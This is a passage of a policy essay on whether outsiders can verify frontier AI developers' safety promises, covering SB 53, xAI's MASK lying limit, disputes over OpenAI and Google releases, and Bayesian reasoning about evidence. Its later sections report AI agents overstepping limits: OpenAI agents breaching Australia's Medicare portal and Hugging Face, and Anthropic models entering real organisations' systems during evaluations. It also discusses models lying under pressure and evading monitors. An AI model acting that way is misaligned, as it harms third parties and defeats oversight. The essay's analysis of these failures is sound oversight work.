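A promise can also include a date and still be impossible for the public to check. In its new framework, OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least once every 12 months from the day SB 53 took effect, so the first assessment is due around the start of January 2027. It doesn't promise to publish the result, so outsiders could not tell if the company skipped the assessment. OpenAI also promises to log material changes within the 30 days that SB 53 allows. Outsiders can check this if they keep old copies of the framework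 and compare them with the current text.

Some legally required reports go only to officials, so only those officials can tell whether a report has arrived. Large developers in California, for example, must send an assessment of the risks from using their models to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they give the office in writing (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

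### A limit on lying, and a score above it

The clearest conflict between a promise and a public fact involves xAI's limit on how often its models lie. The company's August 2025 framework based this limit on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure to lie will state things it otherwise treats as false. In Gallagher's account, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on this test. One week after setting this limit, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9%.

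Chance can't explain a gap of that size. On a test with 1,000 independent questions, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 1.6 percentage points, so a score of 71.9% is nearly 14 standard errors above the limit.

xAI did not dispute the score. It said that the limit didn't apply, because it had designed the model for coding. This is a weak defence if the framework contained no exception for coding models, and Gallagher describes none. She also argues that the danger of losing control of a model may be greater when it works as an agent, as coding models often do. There is something to be said on the other side, since a programmer who wants a function written may not care much how the model answers questions designed to tempt it into lying. That would have been a good reason to write an exception into the framework in August. It is less convincing as an explanation a week later.

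xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking came in at 49%, just under the limit. Perhaps the criticism worked, and the company made sure that this model passed. But on the same assumption of 1,000 questions, nobody could reliably distinguish a model that lies 49% of the time from one that lies 51% of the time. A developer can also train a model until it passes a particular test without making it much more honest elsewhere. Outsiders can check whether a reported score is below 50% without learning whether the limit has made anyone safer.

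People could catch xAI only because it had published its MASK score. If it had left MASK out of the documentation for Grok Code Fast 1, outsiders would have had to run the test themselves, and the company could have disputed their settings or grading. Critics in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute also relied on the company's own disclosure, OpenAI's announcement that the model had reached its "high" category for cybersecurity.

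Suppose a developer expects to lose $20 million in business if it publishes a score above its own limit, and $5 million if it publishes no score at all. If it releases the model anyway, it will leave out the score. Outsiders can remove this incentive by treating a missing score at least as harshly as a bad one, but this is fair only if the company promised in advance to publish the score for every model. Otherwise they can't tell a company that is hiding a result from one that never ran the test. So a limit such as xAI's needs a second promise, to publish the result whatever it is.

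### When the wording is arguable

There was little doubt about the public facts of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a model with high cybersecurity risk to have special safeguards against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this was the first model to reach that level. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released it without those safeguards.

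OpenAI answered that the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company conceded its framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report released with the model. Gallagher found two statements in that report hard to reconcile. OpenAI wrote in the introduction that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged much later that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

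Several outside readers saw no ambiguity in the rule. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said so publicly, and Gallagher reports that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same conclusion. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

If high cyber risk is enough to require the safeguards, the public can largely check for a breach, because OpenAI's own announcement settles whether they were required and outsiders need only find out whether they were in place. OpenAI's added condition, that the model must also have long-range autonomy, makes a breach almost impossible for the public to check, since OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure that autonomy. The company relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project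 objected that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. That is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't prove that the newer model had enough autonomy to require the safeguards.

The disagreement was over the wording, so more evidence about the model wouldn't have resolved it. Someone would have to decide what the framework meant, and as Gallagher points out, no independent body exists to do this before a model ships. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and customers could adopt the same rule for safety promises. A company would then have a reason to remove ambiguities before it could benefit from them, though it might also respond by promising less.

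xAI and Google defended themselves in much the same way. xAI accepted the score and said that its limit didn't cover coding models, and Google accepted that the card came after the model and said that the release was experimental. A company can hardly deny a fact that everyone can look up, so it argues about scope instead. Outsiders who want a checkable promise should therefore pay most attention to the sentence that says which models it covers, and to whether the company can add exceptions afterwards.

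### What readers of a document cannot check

Readers can count the tests in a system card, but they can't tell from the card whether the company ran them properly or reported all the results. The same limit applies to Google's statement in February 2026 that it had done additional safety evaluations on its updated Deep Think mode.

Even an honest card can leave out facts that readers need to interpret it. OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 and revised its alignment section six days later. It clarified which evaluations it had built after training the model, and how the honeypot evaluation related to training and to the Hugging Face attack. This matters because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training without behaving well elsewhere. OpenAI also expanded its warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in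 other settings. A careful reader of the first version could have noticed that these points were unclear, but only OpenAI could clarify them.

A developer with a limited safety budget can spend it on testing or on polishing its model card, and outsiders see only the card. Rewarding companies for what outsiders can check may therefore produce more documents without more safety. But a published claim at least gives people something definite to contradict. If a former employee later says that the company never ran a test whose result appears in the card, the employee is accusing it of publishing a falsehood, rather than making an unverifiable complaint about carelessness.

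### What the breaches cost

None of these episodes seems to have harmed the company involved much. Gallagher describes no penalty for xAI over its late framework or the release of Grok Code Fast 1, and the company went on releasing models. Google received an embarrassing letter. Some damage may be invisible, since customers who choose another supplier don't usually announce their reasons. But if safety promises had decided many large contracts, the companies would probably advertise their compliance more, and they would spend less time arguing about scope.

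Fines could have added little, since three violations of SB 53 would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, the attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. By early December 2026, California had announced no fine over that model or the missing tiers.

The state did act against OpenAI in the autumn, but for a different reason. On September 29, two weeks after Forlini's article, Attorney General Rob Bonta served the company with a subpoena as part of an investigation into incidents involving its models (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The department had opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack the month before, while continuing to monitor the whole industry's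 compliance with California law. Bonta also said his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. He wants money and a court order to stop the risky activities, according to Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. OpenAI replied that he appeared to be singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The caption of the California Attorney General's complaint cites the unfair-competition and nuisance statutes but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because California can use its unfair-competition law against business practices that other statutes forbid. But the complaint opens with the Hugging Face attack, which is far more serious than a missing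 line in a system card.

Four days earlier, advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins by describing attacks and other incidents in which AI agents acted without human control, and argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent more harm. The plaintiffs may be right about the danger, but suing five developers at once is an imprecise way to enforce promises. If a developer expects to be sued whether or not it publishes its documents on time, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to publish them.

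Visibility may still have an effect, since these cases cover only promises that companies broke, or arguably broke. A company is most likely to break a promise when it expects the breach to do it little harm. The cases leave out every company that published a framework on time because failing to do so would have been embarrassing. Twelve developers did publish policies, most of them before any law required it, and xAI eventually replaced its placeholders with a real document. Some of these companies would probably have published anyway, so nobody knows how much difference the threat of embarrassment made.

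## Promises whose breach gives only a noisy signal

Many safety promises concern how well a company does something, such as how thoroughly it tests its models or how strongly it protects their weights. Outsiders can't detect a breach of such a promise from a missed deadline or a missing document. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), for example, a model that could give serious help to someone misusing it is fit for release if safeguards have reduced the risk to "an appropriate level proportionate to the risk". The framework recommends a level of security for the weights of such a model, but Google may decide that another level is adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies do. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

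Two well-informed engineers inside the company could disagree about whether it had kept a promise like this. Outsiders know much less, but they still have some evidence, because careless work tends to leave somewhat different traces from careful work.

### What outsiders can look at

A system card with little detail is a bad sign, since a company that ran few tests has little to report. But a careful company may leave out details that would help someone make a weapon, or may write the card in a hurry after months of good testing. A careless company can also fill many pages with results from easy tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations in a uniform way, warns of "safetywashing", where developers use complete documentation as evidence that the evaluation behind it was good.

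Outsiders sometimes also learn how much time and access a company gave to independent testers before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that these testers often get limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. A short period of outside testing doesn't prove that the company was careless, because its own staff may have tested the model for months. A long period may also achieve little if the testers can only use the finished product, which refuses dangerous requests. Details about the type of access are therefore more informative than the number of weeks. For GPT-5, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of the model as well as the final candidates,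 and offered access without the usual filters and safety training.

Once a model is on the market, anyone can test it. If researchers extract instructions for a nerve agent within hours of release, the company probably didn't try very hard to extract them beforehand. But thousands of people attack a popular model, and some of them will find a weakness that diligent testers missed. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so even a careful evaluation before release can miss a dangerous ability. Outsiders' tests can miss it for the same reason. Outsiders may also find nothing because they lack the expertise to judge whether the instructions would work. Weeks of public testing may therefore fail to expose a careless company.

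Security incidents are particularly hard to interpret. A break-in suggests weak defences, but a skilled foreign intelligence service may get into a well-defended company, and a company with valuable models attracts more attacks. A company with poor security may have no known incidents because it never detected the break-ins. If companies report what they find, the more careful company could therefore have the longer list of incidents, and outsiders who count incidents might trust the wrong company.

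### How much one bad sign should change an outsider's mind

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a company tested its new model carelessly. On the day of release, someone publishes a serious jailbreak. The outsider believes this happens to 40% of carelessly tested models and 10% of carefully tested ones.

Out of 100 companies like this one, 20 would be careless, and 8 of those would suffer the jailbreak. The other 80 would be careful, and 8 of those would suffer it too. Half of the companies with a jailbreak are therefore careless, so the outsider should now put the chance of careless testing at 50%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

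(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.08 / 0.16 = 0.5

Working with odds is often easier. The likelihood ratio of a sign is its probability after a breach divided by its probability when the company kept its promise, here 40% / 10% = 4. The outsider began with odds of 1 to 4 that the company was careless, and multiplying by 4 makes them even. A second independent sign of the same strength raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%, and a third raises the probability to about 94%.

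This multiplication works only if the signs are independent. Among careful companies, those with one sign must be no more likely than the rest to have the other, and the same must hold among careless companies. Signs with a common cause don't meet this condition. Suppose the second sign is a widely shared screenshot of the model giving dangerous advice. Once a jailbreak is circulating, people will use it to make such screenshots whether or not the company tested carefully. If the screenshot then appears in 70% of careless cases and 60% of careful ones, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2, and the probability rises from 50% to 54%. Ten newspaper articles about the same jailbreak may add no further evidence.

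The absence of a bad sign is also evidence, though usually weaker. If no jailbreak appears on the first day, the outsider's estimate of the probability that the company was careless falls from 20% to about 14%. It doesn't fall further because 60% of careless companies also get through the first day without a jailbreak.

People who start from different beliefs will disagree after seeing the same sign. Someone who thought there was a 5% chance that the company was careless would go up to 17%, while someone who started at 50% would go up to 80%. A company's critics and defenders can therefore both be reasoning correctly from the same news, and they would need several more independent signs before they agreed.

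The 40% and 10% are the weakest part of the example, because nobody has measured such rates for AI companies. Measuring them would require many releases where researchers eventually learned how carefully the company had tested. Until then, outsiders are guessing how strong each sign is. Even if the numbers are right, half of the companies dropped by a customer who left after every first-day jailbreak would be careful ones.

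### The Deep Think update

Google's February 2026 release of a new version of Deep Think shows how outsiders have to reason in practice. Deep Think is a mode in which a Gemini model spends much more computing power on a question before it answers. On February 12, Google announced a "major upgrade" in *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, with a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with unfamiliar puzzles. The post reported several other record results in mathematics, programming and science, but no safety results. Google also published a document explaining how it ran the capability benchmarks.

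Gallagher points out that Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had already evaluated for safety, had scored 31.1% on the same test. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the update, because the natural baseline is the earlier version of Deep Think. When Google introduced that version, it reported a score of 45.1% with code execution. Still, a rise from 45.1% to 84.6% is very large.

Google had promised to reassess a model after a material increase in performance, so the jump in the score was good evidence that it had to reassess this one. The jump gave little evidence of whether Google had done so, because the score would have been the same either way.

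The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of that model applied. This answer made it more likely that Google had skipped the assessment, since a company that has just finished new tests would normally mention them. When the group followed up, Google said that additional safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch, but it had not published them.

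Google's first answer had a respectable argument behind it. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that a model's abilities depend on how much computing power a user devotes to each question. Anyone willing to pay could already have built a similar system around Gemini 3 Pro, so selling one ready-made would add little danger. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, raised two objections. If outsiders could build such a system, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro in that form when it first released it. And selling the system ready-made makes it available to people who could never have built it themselves.

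A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it described in *Gemini 3.1 Pro* as the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the Deep Think results. This model scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 without Deep Think, so most of the jump came from the new model rather than from more time to think. Gallagher concludes that users appear to have had an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to the evaluation of the previous model.

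Gemini 3.1 Pro came with its own model card, which made a breach look less likely. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a full evaluation under the company's framework, focused on Deep Think mode. The model stayed below the alert thresholds (warning levels set below the dangerous ones) for weapons, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment. In cybersecurity it passed the alert threshold, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but not the dangerous level. The card includes some quite specific results, such as an average of 1.27 on a set of AI research tasks, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, on a scale that compares the model with human experts.

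The card gives no dates for the tests. Google may have finished them before February 12 or done some of them in the following week. A full evaluation in five areas takes time, so Google probably began before the update went out, although a large company with the tools ready could do a lot of testing in seven days.

An outsider might combine this evidence as follows, using invented numbers. Suppose she begins with a 20% chance that Google launched the update without an assessment of the new model. She judges the spokesperson's first answer and the missing safety results, taken together, to be four times as likely if Google skipped the assessment as if it did one, so she raises her estimate to 50%. She treats the two signs as one piece of evidence because the people who wrote the announcement and the people who answered the press may all have thought of Deep Think as a feature of Gemini 3 Pro,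 which would help explain both. She then judges the later statement and the detailed card to be half as likely if Google skipped the assessment, which lowers her estimate to 33%. If she thought that a full evaluation could hardly fit into a week, she might judge them one-fifth as likely instead, and her estimate would fall to 17%.

On this evidence Google probably did test the new model before launch, at least in part. But the spokesperson's first answer misidentified the model behind the update, and the public learned this only when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later. According to thezvi, Google also maintained that the update didn't strictly trigger the framework. The framework's text gives some support to that view, since Google doesn't have to repeat the steps of a risk assessment where an earlier one "is still appropriate". But it is hard to see how Google could know that the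 old assessment was still appropriate for a model this much better without doing most of the new one.

The results on the card don't show whether Google acted properly either. They suggest that the update was not dangerous by Google's own standards, but a company that skips its tests can also release a safe model by luck. For a week, Google was roughly in the position of a company that publishes nothing. Nathan Calvin of Encode complained at the time that such a company may get a free pass, while one that discloses its risks gets the scrutiny.

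### How informative are published evaluations?

The Deep Think case would have been easier to judge if companies reported their tests in a standard way. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed such a standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The standard is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological knowledge. The criteria include whether a report gives a sample question, identifies the exact version of the model, describes how hard the testers tried to draw out its abilities, and compares its score with human experts' scores. Each criterion has a minimum requirement for partial credit and a longer list of requirements for full credit.

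In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most cases, two of them scored each test separately before all three discussed the result, and they sent their judgements to the companies for comment. Of the 23 criteria in their summary, eight were met in full by at least one report, eight were met only in part, and seven were met by none. Reed and colleagues found no sample questions, no full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and no concrete statement of which results would have changed the company's conclusion.

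Individual tests were reported less well than that summary suggests, because the good practices were scattered across the reports. The best-reported test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. The best for Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and the best for Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. These were among the most detailed reports of their time, and some other companies had published too little for Reed and colleagues to score. The sample is small and, for this industry, old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was getting more detailed.

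A low score on STREAM is only a weak sign of careless testing. McCaslin and colleagues emphasise that the standard measures the quality of a company's reporting, not the quality of its tests or the conclusions it draws from them. Google might have scored low because it tends to write short model cards.

The missing details can matter a great deal, however. In one of the tests in the o3 report, a model must find the fault in a virology experiment. OpenAI used a version with a single correct choice, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. A reader would conclude that o3 was no better at virology. But SecureBio, the organisation that developed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct choice. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Readers who saw only the easier version's results would miss an improvement that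 anyone worried about biological weapons would want to know about. OpenAI wasn't necessarily careless, since SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out.

Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on six tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of the tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On the virology test, the humans had taken the harder version. The comparison with experts makes the model's scores look much more worrying than the comparison with older models does.

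Other critics have found similar problems. The main complaint about OpenAI's biology tests in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* is that the company concluded its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help without explaining how it got there from the scores. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* points out that companies rarely test a model both before and after adding safeguards. Results from before show what a thief or a successful jailbreaker would get, while results from after show what an ordinary user gets, so a company that publishes only the later results can make a dangerous model look harmless.

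Most of the evidence also comes from the companies. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to whoever ran them and finds that 68% were internal. Some of the outside evaluators had received money from the developers whose models they helped to evaluate. A favourable result from a tester who depends on the company may still be correct, but it is weaker evidence than the same result from an independent tester.

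Few customers will check a system card item by item, so many will rely on people who summarise the evidence. In July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). On risk assessment, which includes both internal and external testing, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got a C+, with OpenAI slightly ahead. Meta got a D+ and xAI a D-, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. The experts worked from public documents and from a survey that five of the companies answered. Their grades are useful to someone who hasn't read the documents, but a poor grade adds little evidence of a breach for someone who has, because it largely reflects the same thin system card.

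Good grades are limited evidence too. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment in the same month that its agents attacked Hugging Face. The experts had stopped collecting evidence in early June, and they were grading mainly how the company tested its models, not how it controlled them in its own experiments. They did recognize the risks of internal deployment, and recommended that OpenAI evaluate them before using a model widely inside the company rather than afterwards.

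### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

A company that takes its safety promises seriously should respond when an independent tester finds a serious problem. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center paper by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, looked for such responses. It drew 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. Of these findings, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described what might be a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

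Casper and his co-authors classed 179 of the findings as significant risks. For 154 of these, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response from the company. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding. They found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

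The 86% may include warnings that companies acted on without saying so, which means it doesn't measure how many they ignored. A company may fix a problem quietly, perhaps to avoid drawing attention to the weakness, or fix it in the next model without mentioning who found it. The Belfer Center researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence that companies respond consistently in a way that others can verify.

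A company's silence about one finding is only weak evidence that it is careless, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 20% of companies are careless and leave 95% of serious findings without a public response. Suppose the other 80% are careful and fix the problems, but respond publicly to only 20% of them. Outsiders would then see silence after 83% of findings, close to the figure in the study, although most companies were fixing what the testers found. One silence would raise the chance that a company is careless only from 20% to 23%, while a documented response would lower it to about 6%. These rates are invented, and the truth may be much worse. The study can't distinguish the two possibilities, because careful companies so rarely respond in public.

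### Making the signals clearer

More disclosure helps only if careful and careless companies would disclose different things. Any company can write that it tested its model rigorously, so outsiders learn almost nothing from the claim. A careless company would find it much harder to publish a list of the tests it ran, with dates and the exact model version, because it would have to invent the entries. One such entry, published on February 12, would have answered most of the questions about Deep Think.

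Companies could also state in advance which results would lead them to conclude that a model is dangerous. A company that waits until it has seen the scores can find a reassuring interpretation of them. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing an indicative set of such results, which the company could revise as it learned more. Readers would then at least see any revision and could ask why it was made.

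Some details have to stay secret, including the methods that elicit a model's most dangerous abilities. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company show these details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement in the report. Readers still don't see the methods, but a careless company would have to deceive a specialist as well as the public.

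The terms on which outsiders test a model matter as much as their findings. The Future of Life Institute describes arrangements for GPT-5 under which testers needed OpenAI's approval to publish findings from before the release, but could freely publish their own later tests of the released model. Suppose a tester would find a serious problem in 60% of carelessly tested models and 20% of carefully tested ones, and the company blocks every unfavourable report. If nobody knows the test took place, the public can't distinguish a blocked report from a test that never happened.

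*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a way to keep some of this information. The developer could have the right to block the findings, but the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the assessment. On the figures above, an assessment with no published findings would be three times as likely at a careless company, so an outsider who put the chance that the company was careless at 20% would raise it to 43%. The increase would be smaller if companies often had good reasons for blocking a report. A stricter agreement would let the developer remove security-sensitive, commercially sensitive or legally protected material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has also proposed this limit. Testers could also publish how much access they had and what they were unable to examine, so that readers would know how much weight to give a clean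 result.

The problem in the Belfer study has a fairly simple remedy. A company could promise to answer every serious outside finding publicly within, say, 90 days, by describing its fix or explaining why it doesn't intend to make one. If describing the fix would be too dangerous, the company could confirm that it has made one and let the original tester check. Outsiders could then see whether the company had answered by the deadline, though they would still have to judge whether the answer was good.

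Security is harder to improve in this way, since a detailed account of a company's defences would also help a thief. Google's framework mentions penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into the company's systems with its permission. A company could let those specialists publish whether they reached the weights of an unreleased model, without describing how. That would be more informative than a count of known incidents, if the specialists could try the methods a real thief would use and the company couldn't suppress the result. An audit with access to internal records could reveal more.

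## Promises whose breach outsiders cannot see

Outsiders often can't see when a company breaks its promises about internal deployment or about reporting test results honestly. If they doubt that a company tested a released model carefully, they can at least test it themselves. They can't do this with a model the company hasn't released, and they can't ask about a test result if they never knew of the test.

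### Models with no outside users

A popular model has millions of users, and if it does something alarming, some of them will post a screenshot. Only the company's staff use an internal model, and many of them see just their own part of the work.

A company's internal conduct matters more as models take on more of its work. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, developers increasingly use their most capable models for safety-critical tasks and to automate parts of their own research. These models often work as agents, carrying out long tasks on the company's computers with little supervision. To keep a promise of close oversight, a company has to limit what its agents can access, run monitors that flag suspicious actions, and have people investigate the flagged actions.

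Independent evaluators have rarely been able to check whether a developer keeps its promises about internal access and monitoring. They usually test a model through an API, an interface for sending it questions and receiving its answers. That shows them how the model responds, but not which servers the company's AI agents can log into or whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts.

A company might promise that its staff will review every flagged action within a day, but then review only 50 of the 1,000 actions its monitors flag daily. Customers would still receive the same product, and the company's website would still describe the promised oversight. The neglect might eventually affect a released product, for instance if an agent wrote faulty code for the next model and no one reviewed it. Outsiders would then see a bug, but they couldn't tell that missed reviews had caused it, because careful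 companies have bugs too.

A breach leaves clearer evidence only if an agent does something outside the company, and even that is rarely enough, because the owner of the affected system has to notice, trace the activity to the developer, and tell the public. Suppose that 10% of lapses in oversight lead an agent into somebody else's system, that owners notice 30% of these intrusions and trace half of those, and that they make half of the traced intrusions public. Then 0.75% of lapses, or about one in 130, become public this way. These rates are invented, but multiplying several modest probabilities gives a very small one. Hugging Face did notice the attack on its systems in July 2026 and announced it. OpenAI confirmed its part five days later.

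### Results that nobody knows to ask for

When xAI set a limit on how often its models could lie, it named the test it would use, so readers would have noticed if a later model card had left that test out. Companies don't name most tests in advance, so readers usually can't tell when one is missing. A company that runs twelve tests and publishes only the nine with reassuring results can produce the same card as a company that ran only nine. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly notes that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

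A company can report selectively within a single test by running it on several versions of the model, or with different prompts and time limits, and reporting only the mildest result. If each run independently has a 40% chance of scoring below the level that would cause alarm, there is a 78% chance that at least one of three runs will. The company can publish that result without stating anything false.

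Staff who throw out a frightening test result may not think they are hiding anything. Tests of AI models often have bugs, so engineers have good reason to look for one when a result is frightening. But if they look only then, they will throw out more bad results than good ones, even if every bug they find is real. Someone reading the final report can't detect this from its numbers.

### Three cases that surfaced late

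In late 2022 Microsoft tested a chatbot in its Bing search engine in India. Outsiders found signs of the test fairly soon. Al-Sibai's *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed them out after the chatbot had launched in the West. But nobody could tell from the chatbot's behaviour whether the Deployment Safety Board, a joint Microsoft and OpenAI committee that reviewed new models, had approved the test.

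The missing approval came up in public about a year and a half later, in a June 2024 New York Times report that the NZ Herald also carried. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that some employees believed the test had used an unreleased version of GPT-4, and that he had heard Microsoft didn't have the board's approval. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that Microsoft denied this, so outsiders had to choose between his second-hand claim and the company's word.

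Outsiders got better evidence in May 2026, about three and a half years after the test, because Elon Musk had sued OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, another former employee, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the board evaluated it (*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, 2026). She didn't think the model was very dangerous, but she wanted the company to follow its safety process reliably before the technology became more powerful. OpenAI may not have been at fault. According to an investigation by The New Yorker, summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI advised against the test but Microsoft went ahead.

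It is not clear that the test broke a public promise. The companies set up the board's procedures in 2021, but Microsoft (2023) described them publicly only after the test. Unless one of the companies had said something similar earlier, Microsoft broke only an internal rule. In the 2023 statement, Microsoft said that models above certain capability thresholds went through a review before their first release, and that it had used this process for several frontier models. A company that had skipped the review once could still truthfully say this, and readers had no reason to ask about the test in India.

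Customers have little hope of checking a developer's safety review, since even senior people at OpenAI had trouble finding out what its safety board had approved. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, says that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the unapproved test. It also says he told them that the safety board had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4, and one director later learned that it had approved only one. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit that Altman had incorrectly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board. She said she did not believe he was telling the truth.

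The second case clearly involves internal deployment. On June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurer. The agent was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after searching billions of training and evaluation runs. On September 10, 83 days after the break-in, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at its address for public tip-offs. The agency's security staff found the email the next afternoon.

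The public heard two weeks later, from the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, that OpenAI's agents had breached Australian government websites without authorization. OpenAI said it had waited so that it could investigate first and give the government a full account. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company has since conceded it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), describes the activity as part of internal training and evaluation.

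According to the California attorney general, OpenAI had told the public that it kept its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The Medicare break-in is good evidence that it didn't. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff, which implies that the monitoring it had in June did not. The delay in telling Australia is a separate failing, because a promise of constant oversight doesn't include a deadline for warning the people whose systems an agent has entered.

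Anthropic found its own incidents a few weeks before OpenAI recorded the Medicare one. It had been testing its models' hacking skills in exercises where a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that helped run the tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three models then got into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic began searching its records on July 23, found all three incidents by the next day, and published its account on July 30.

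Neither Anthropic nor its partner Irregular knew that the machines were online, and neither noticed what had happened for about three months. By the time Anthropic published, it had contacted two of the three affected organisations, and neither of them had noticed anything. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections beforehand, or watching the logs as the tests ran, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

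Anthropic did not clearly break a promise. Its post doesn't mention one, and the closest commitments in its safety framework concern the theft of model weights, but these tests did not expose the weights. The company was measuring a model's dangerous abilities before release, as safety frameworks call for. But if it had promised the public that its tests were sealed off from the internet, it would have been breaking that promise while believing it was keeping it. The threat of punishment can't make a company stop something it doesn't know it is doing, though it might lead the company to check more often.

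There is other evidence that developers overlook weaknesses in their own oversight. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. *Embedded Assessments* reports that the staff member found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

### What the known cases leave out

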